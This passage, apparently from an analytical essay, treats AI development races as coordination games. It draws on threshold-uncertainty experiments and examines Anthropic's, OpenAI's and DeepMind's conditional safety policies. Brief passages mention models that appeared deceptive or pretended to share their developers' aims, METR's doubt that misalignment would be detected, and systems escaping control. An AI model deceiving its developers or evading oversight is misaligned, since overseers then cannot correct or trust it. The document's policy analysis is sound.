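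The alternative is to act before the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting AI training and tracking chips until developers can build superintelligence safely. It acknowledges that this would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. Early limits on chips would slow the growth that shortens Gan's window, but the leader would have to make these sacrifices before it has seen the danger. The conditional treaty postpones them, but its signatories would need inspectors in place before the trigger, because negotiating access afterwards would use up the time they had to respond.

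## Experiments on cooperation when the danger threshold is known or uncertain

A treaty or policy that takes effect at a danger threshold works only if the parties can tell where the threshold is. Researchers have studied how much this matters through laboratory games that groups play for money, usually with climate change in mind.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost their savings with a known probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent. Ten groups played at each probability.

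A player who gives a fair share of the target, €20, is certain to keep the other €20 if the group meets it. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Meeting the target together is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent. Five of the ten groups met it at that level, one did at 50 percent and none did at 10 percent. Half the groups therefore failed even when everybody knew the target and stood to gain from meeting it, although the players had no way to discuss their plans.

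### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. Each member of a group of ten had €31 and could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. They then all contributed once, at the same time.

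Suppose the threshold is 150 chips. If all ten players give 15, each pays €6, gets €7.50 back and ends with €32.50. A player who gives nothing while the others give 15 saves the €6 but makes the group miss the threshold, and ends with €22.75. Each player therefore does best to give 15 if the others do. If nobody else gives anything, one player can't reach the threshold alone and does best to give nothing too, which leaves everyone with €16. This makes it a coordination game, like the assurance game between two developers.

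Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Including the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs the player who gives it €1 and is worth €0.20 to that player and €2 to the group. The group does best if everyone gives all 20 chips, which leaves each player with €30. But a player who holds back the ten expensive chips while the others give everything gets €38. With a range this wide, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone is tempted to hold back, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to give anything.

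Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect here. If the threshold is 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who gives nothing gains only €5.25 before counting the loss. Even the smallest possible loss is larger than that gain, so each player still does best to contribute.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested these predictions on 400 students, with ten groups in each version.

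| Threshold | Loss per player | Average proposal for the group | Average given by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. Each of the two failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, groups proposed more than those with a known threshold but gave about half as much. This was still more than the predicted zero, though mostly in cheap chips. Roughly four players in five broke their pledges. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used their proposals to encourage others to give.

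### How narrow the range has to be

If the possible thresholds span R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. It is worth its price of €1 only if

R ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for this dividing line by testing ranges on either side of it, all centred on 150.

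| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the next version, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss.

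The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would make full contributions an equilibrium even with thresholds from 100 to 200. So an uncertain threshold needn't prevent cooperation on AI if every developer expects a loss far larger than what it would give up by showing restraint. But developers disagree about what loss to expect. In the version with a known threshold and a €15 loss, a player who thought crossing the threshold had less than a 35 percent chance of causing the loss would do better to give nothing. Uncertainty about the impact did no harm in the laboratory because even the smallest possible loss was large enough to deter everyone.

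*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round game played by 240 people in Western Australia. The game was much like Milinski's, with proposals and pledges added. Ninety percent of groups gave enough when the threshold was known to be $120. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent gave $120 or more.

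Two other versions began with that wide range and narrowed it without notice before the sixth round, as an early warning from scientists might. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made little difference, and 40 percent of groups reached $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the share to 70 percent. With only ten groups in each version, however, the improvement over 30 percent could be due to chance. A group that gave that version's average of $124 would still have had about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

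### From poker chips to AI developers

The players in these games were mostly students, with a few tens of euros or dollars at stake. They paid for protection, whereas developers that pause give up progress. Generous players could also make up for those who gave little, but developers that pause can't make up for a rival that crosses the threshold.

The biggest difference from the AI race is that nobody in these games gained by being ahead. Suppose that every chip a player held back also earned that player €1 at the other players' expense, as a racing developer might take customers from one that paused. With the threshold known to be 150, the gain from giving nothing would rise from €5.25 to €20.25, which is more than the €15 loss, so even a known threshold would no longer keep the group cooperating.

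Milinski's groups did better when the risk was higher. But in the AI race experiment described earlier, where players did gain by being ahead, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent didn't make people choose more safely. That race had no threshold, though, so it doesn't show how people respond to an uncertain one.

Developers also start from unequal positions. In an earlier game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, a computer made three players in each group give the maximum for three rounds and the other three give nothing, which left the second three richer. The richer players kept giving less afterwards. When players could make pledges, the richer ones promised to make up the difference, and far more groups avoided disaster. However, that game had a known threshold, and pledges were much less reliable in games without one.

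### Whether anyone can locate the threshold

With AI, people are unsure both where danger begins and how close a given model is to that point. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to reduce both kinds of uncertainty by proposing six capabilities as tripwires, including advising a non-expert on a biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities and automating AI research. He looked for threats with a realistic chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

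The company policies of the time relied on fairly easy tests, such as questions about weapons. As long as models failed these tests, developers could be confident that they were far from any tripwire. Karnofsky warned that once models passed, the tests would neither reassure anyone nor show that a model was dangerous. He therefore suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model did well, the developer should act on the assumption that it might well have the dangerous capability.

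Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Developers have more powerful models by the time such studies finish.

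Test design also creates doubt. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice.

AI therefore looks more like the games with a wide range of thresholds. Developers could agree on a more visible limit, such as a cap on computing power, but crossing a negotiated limit carries no automatic penalty, so someone has to impose one. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for the climate and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as others do. An AI agreement might restrict access to advanced chips in the same way.

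### Developers that measure their own triggers

In the laboratory, a spinning wheel or a computer determined the threshold in front of everyone, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether it has crossed one. Because it chooses the tests, the standard of proof and when to announce the result, it can delay the finding without lying.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much room there is for judgement. One of its thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the speed of the company's capabilities progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models hadn't reached that point, and METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data.

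METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated from test scores that capabilities had progressed since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, an early warning that put the threshold within 30 percent either way made little difference, and METR's interval is wider than that in relative terms.

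With evidence this imprecise, when a rule applies depends largely on the standard of proof. If the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate grows, two developers could claim to be following the same written threshold but act at different estimates. A developer that acts once it can no longer rule out a doubling would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits until it is confident of a doubling would act at about 2.5.

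Outside experts disagreed with the company about the date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

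*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. If the July models had met the threshold, the company took almost four months to conclude this. Between August and October, it finished training two more internal models.

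None of this shows that Anthropic delayed on purpose. It invited METR in and didn't wait for proof from current models. When it was unsure about biological risks in 2025, it added the stricter safeguards anyway. But it considered the burden of those safeguards reasonable, and it has warned that a single company may be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. A developer has much more reason to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor when the alternative is a long pause.

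Outside measurement only partly solves the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure is meant to solve this dilemma.

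An outside reviewer may also lack a good way to measure risk. In October, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded. METR's main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. It considered the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's main reason for reassurance becomes weaker with each new model, and a trigger based on such methods might not go off in time.

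### Retroactive commitments

Some critics propose "retroactive if-then commitments", which would hold developers to thresholds that people would have chosen years ago. In 2020, for example, someone might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. These critics think developers should now stop until safety researchers agree on the right precautions and the companies have put them in place. They consider a system that looks potentially dangerous reason enough to stop, even if it didn't meet every condition exactly.

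The argument is a useful check on thresholds that move whenever a model approaches them, but it doesn't show that anyone broke a promise. People who invent a 2020 threshold now know what models have done since, so they can choose one that models have passed. The conditions that companies published are a fairer test. When Anthropic's models approached its biology threshold, the company added safeguards and carried on, which an if-then commitment permits as long as the safeguards are ready.

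The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the imagined thresholds were too cautious, though defenders of the developers might cite it. If models had passed five such thresholds, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 59 percent chance of no disaster.

In terms of the chip game, the critics want everyone to assume that the threshold is at the dangerous end of its range and contribute all 20 chips. This is the best plan for the group when the loss is large enough, but a player who follows it alone gives up all 20 chips and barely reduces the danger. A retroactive commitment would therefore need a rival trigger as well. It would also need a clearer way to end, because safety researchers might disagree about which precautions are sufficient for as long as they have disagreed about the danger.

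## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

AI companies have been writing if-then rules since 2023, and several refer to competitors. To analyze one as a strategy, it helps to separate the trigger, the company's response, and the conditions that let the company stop.

### A pause whatever rivals did

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger protection against misuse and theft than the one below it. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training, delay release, or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

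The trigger was a set of tests that Anthropic designed to give early warning of danger. The company would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It aimed for models to trigger the tests at one-sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous, so that no model could go from harmless to dangerous between rounds of testing. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, training would stop. Training could resume if closer study showed that the test had been too cautious, or once the next level's safeguards were in place.

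In a footnote to its safety policy, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as a reason to accept danger from its own, because that would encourage a "race to the bottom". But it allowed itself to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help with defence. An ordinary competitor that skimped on safety would not have met that description.

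As a strategy, this was close to the rule with only a capability trigger, under which a developer pauses in the face of high danger even if its rival races. In the simple two-developer game, pausing while the rival races lowers the developer's payoff. Anthropic seems to have expected a pause to cost it money, since it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. It also kept a more general way out, since its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives the company's safety reports.

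### An exit for careless rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a broader exception, which Williams and Freund trace to the policy's second version, of October 2024. In the May 2025 text, it appears in a footnote to the paragraph on amendments. It applies if another developer passes one of the policy's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

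That footnote moved the policy closer to the rule that combines both triggers, which was the best reply in every situation of the two-developer game. However, the footnote allowed but did not require Anthropic to loosen its safeguards, so a rival could not be sure what Anthropic would do.

How much risk one more careless developer adds depends on the kind of danger. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little by withholding the same help. But if each company's strongest system has its own chance of escaping control, the risks accumulate. Suppose five developers each run an independent 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The first adds 20 percentage points to the total, the second adds 16 and the fifth adds about 8. Each can argue that it adds less than the one before, but together they bring the risk to 67 percent. The 2023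 footnote had ruled out this kind of argument.

### Version 3.0 and the commitments about competitors

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0, it explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused while others raced ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

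The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most on AI that can dramatically accelerate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish regular Risk Reports. It kept its existing safeguards but said that it could not, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

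Appendix A links the two lists by setting out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The table follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It also includes a fourth situation that is not in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | When it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
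| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary | When it has caught up with their protection |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | When it matches the safeguard |
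| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and is careless or hard to judge | No specific duty to delay | – |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so the first two situations now depend mainly on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

In the first situation, Anthropic's duty to delay lasts no longer than its lead. If the nearest rival is four months behind and keeps going, the duty ends after about four months. It might not apply at all, because a rival four months behind may "soon" have such a model too. A rule like this matters more when the lead is long, as in Gan's simulations, where a leader that paused alone could greatly reduce the risk.

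The second situation requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive competitor can remove the duty. If Anthropic were independently 90 percent confident about each of three competitors, it would be only 73 percent confident about all three, which may not count as strong evidence.

The third requires the least of Anthropic, because it covers one safeguard at a time, excludes any that would burden Anthropic more than the competitor, and doesn't require a delay. It fits the "race to the top" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This gives a rival a commercial reason to match a safeguard, though it probably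 works better for safeguards that are easy to adopt than for a long pause.

In the fourth situation, Anthropic has left itself free to choose whether to pause. In April 2026 it added what it called a clarification, saying that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. In the July text, it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It used that freedom in November, when it held back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a competitor deciding whether to be careful cannot count on Anthropic to make the same choice next time.

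Anthropic also judges which situation it is in, and expects that it will often have to use its best judgement because it lacks the information to be sure. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other developers' systems, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, which has to compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

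Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report that covers highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 Charter. It would stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would have to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

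Under this rule, a careful rival's success triggers restraint. Whether OpenAI would want to keep the promise depends on how much it would mind losing. Suppose it had a 40 percent chance of winning if it kept competing, and that helping the rival would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent. Let its own safe success be worth 1 and the rival's safe success be worth v. Helping is then worth 0.9v, and competing is worth 0.7(0.4 + 0.6v), so helping is at least as good when v is about 0.58 or more. A company that valued its rival's safe success that much would keep the promise without an outside enforcer. A company that valued only its own victory would be tempted to decide that no rival was careful enough to qualify for help.

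According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. Their 2025 versions included clauses about competitors that resembled Anthropic's footnote.

| Policy | Trigger | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
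| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some protocols itself | None in the clause |

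OpenAI's clause was the most demanding of the three. It applied only after a rival had acted, whereas Anthropic could also act on a forecast, and it required OpenAI to stay more protective than that rival. If two developers both followed such a rule, neither could cite the other as a reason to become less protective than it. Both could still lower their safeguards towards those of a third developer that had no such rule, subject to the limit on overall risk.

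Google DeepMind based its clause on the argument that some protections do little good unless everyone adopts them. That is reasonable for some kinds of risk, but competitors could learn little from the wording about what they had to do for Google DeepMind to keep its safeguards. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

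### When loosening deters and when it spreads

A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards when a rival defects can work as a punishment. In the earlier example of developers A and B, with a 10 percent risk of disaster, each gets 3 if both pause, a lone racer expects 3.6, and two racers expect 0.9 each. A pauses unless it concludes that B is racing. A has probability d of noticing in time that B is racing, and probability f of wrongly concluding that B is racing when B has paused.

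If B pauses, it gets 3 unless A makes that mistake, and nothing if A does. Its expected payoff is 3(1 − f). If B races, it expects 3.6 − 2.7d. B therefore does at least as well by pausing when

d ≥ (0.6 + 3f)/2.7.

| Chance that A mistakes a pause for a race, f | Lowest chance of noticing a real race that deters B, d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 100% |

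If A never mistakes a pause for a race, it needs to notice only about two in nine of B's races to deter B. B must also know that A would notice this often, because B won't be deterred if it expects its race to stay secret. As A's mistakes become more common, B gains less from pausing, since A may race anyway. If A mistakes a pause for a race more than 70 percent of the time, B will race even if A is certain to notice.

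A has a reason to make such mistakes, because it expects 3.6 instead of 3 when it races against a paused B. If nobody else can check the evidence, A can use the clause as an excuse by presenting its own defection as a response to B's. OpenAI's conditions made this harder by requiring the company to confirm the facts and announce the change. Anthropic's 2025 clause would at least have required a public admission about the overall risk.

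A clause that lets a company act on forecasts of a rival's behavior can encourage the behavior it is meant to guard against. If company A may loosen its safeguards because company B seems about to cross a threshold, B has to expect A to move first. That gives B a reason to hurry, which would make A's forecast come true.

Appendix A changes what happens when developers know little about each other. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two developers follow the second row of the Appendix A table, and neither has strong evidence that the other is careful. Neither has to do more than its own minimum. Under the 2025 policy, both would have kept their stronger safeguards unless they had evidence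 that the other was careless.

Critch and colleagues found the reverse for computer programs that can read each other's code, where it is the more guarded rule that leads to a joint pause. Companies cannot inspect each other nearly that thoroughly, so the starting point matters a great deal. Anthropic hopes developers will invest in demonstrating their safety to one another. Under Appendix A, a careful developer that keeps its safety work secret gets the same response as a careless one.

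None of these clauses deters a rival that would race regardless of what others did, but they still protect the company that has them from having to pause alone.

### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

Many critics of version 3.0 thought Anthropic had recast an unconditional promise as a conditional one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

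The policy texts support each side for a different period. From October 2024, the policy included an exit for Anthropic if competitors were careless, though in a footnote. The 2023 policy had no such exit. It made an exception for a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but expressly ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse. It is therefore too strong to say that the exit was always there, and people who relied on the first version had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise.

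In 2023, Anthropic could have adopted an escape clause for companies facing reckless competitors. METR, whose staff developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, had recommended it. A company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal danger.

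Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It expected the higher safety levels to be very hard to reach alone, and cited RAND's view that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". It thought that defining those levels so that they were easy to meet would defeat their purpose. It also found government action slow, and the evidence from its thresholds too ambiguous to persuade others. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

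Karnofsky also argued that when a rule demands a drastic response, the people who decide whether it has been triggered are under pressure to say it hasn't. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps of several years. Version 3.0 relieves that pressure, but it may give a company that wants to go ahead a reason to find that its competitors are close behind or careless.

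Anthropic officially attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not think of the race as a coordination problem or consider better coordination a key aim of these policies. If he is right, some competitors would not want a joint pause even if they could have one, and Appendix A's offer to match careful rivals will rarely apply.

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had already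 doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Williams and Freund also have reservations about Anthropic's decision. A company that pauses sends a much stronger warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some might use the decision as a reason to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also think that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, and that it could have made unconditional promises that required little sacrifice, such as requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models.

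Zvi Mowshowitz judged the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but concluded that it had broken promises people relied on. In his view, this made later cooperation harder, both among the companies and between them and governments. Rivals will remember what happened to this pledge when they decide whether to trust a future one. The comparison of three options leaves out this harm because it affects agreements nobody has made yet.

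The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while trying to be the first to build it. The organizers also pointed to Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause alone. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and that some of the others favour faster AI development. By the organizers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

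In an assurance game, a player can consistently warn against a race while taking part in it, because it can prefer that everyone pause and still do best to race if the others are racing. The charge of inconsistency is stronger against a leader, whose own speed determines the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Appendix A accordingly commits Anthropic to do more when it is in the lead, but leaves Anthropic to decide whether it is.

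### What a revisable pledge can signal

Everyone knew that Anthropic could amend its policy. Such a promise still has some force if the company would lose something by breaking it, such as staff, customers or public trust. In the example with a 10 percent risk of disaster, a company that has promised to pause gains 0.6 by breaking the promise if its rival has paused, and 0.9 if its rival is racing. If breaking the promise also brings a loss of 0.75, even an unconditionally worded promise works as a conditional one, because the company will keep it only if its rival pauses.

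On this reasoning, a competitor might have expected version 3.0 all along. The change would be harder on anyone who took the wording literally, and critics report that Anthropic employees had encouraged them to do so. In the example, an unconditional promise would be believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 0.9, which is more than a company would want to risk if it thought its rivals would race.

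Publishing a pledge reveals little about a company's intentions if an insincere company would publish the same one. Keeping the pledge can reveal more, depending on how burdensome that is. For example, assume outsiders see a 50 percent chance that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company always keeps its word. If compliance is so easy that an insincere company would also comply 90 percent of the time, seeing the company comply raises their confidence that it is sincere only to 53 percent. If an insincere company would comply just 10 percent of the time, their confidence rises to 91 percent. The stricter safeguards Anthropic adopted in May 2025 took a lot of work, but the company described the burden as reasonable. They are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if keeping a pledge required a long pause.

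Anthropic changed some of the policy's requirements shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before reaching the third. Later revisions dropped that promise, and in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the discrepancy at the time. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated, and the company pointed out that it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though not the detailed tests it had promised.

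Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with real access to the models. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made a sensible correction or dropped a requirement it had found too hard to meet.

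Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic revised the policy eight times, about once every four months. Most of the changes were small, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Still, a competitor considering a year-long pause based on Anthropic's current rules would have to expect those rules to change during that year.

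A competitor might also get no warning that Anthropic's policy is changing. Until 2026 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 lets it publish them on the same day. The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires six months' notice of withdrawal. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from competitors, but it only has to consult the Trust before rewriting the policy, including the rule that requires approval. Requiring advance notice and the Trust's approval for policy changes would constrain Anthropic little in normal times and make its promises to competitors more credible.

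Karnofsky would answer that a policy of this kind can work without binding anyone, as long as the company finds it embarrassing to miss a standard it has set for itself. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse. The public goals that replaced some of the old requirements have also had results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had planned to build a system by January 2027 that could find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all its outside testers together. It finished in October 2026. But Anthropic wanted to do this work and could do it without slowing down. Meeting such goals therefore reveals little about what Anthropic will do when restraint would put it at a disadvantage, which is what a competitor needs to know.

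Amodei makes another conditional promise in his November essay. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Competitors cannot check whether this condition has been met, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

A company's claims about its past restraint are more believable when made to investors, because false statements to investors can have legal consequences. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders could ever confirm a delay in Anthropic's training, since only the company knows the original schedule. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus. But liability for false statements doesn't oblige a company to show the same restraint again.

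## The pauses of 2026 and the call to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their rivals paused too. Under this kind of rival trigger, a company has to join a pause but never has to start one, so if every company follows it, they can all keep racing without breaking their word. The pauses that did happen in 2026 started for other reasons.

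### OpenAI pauses some training

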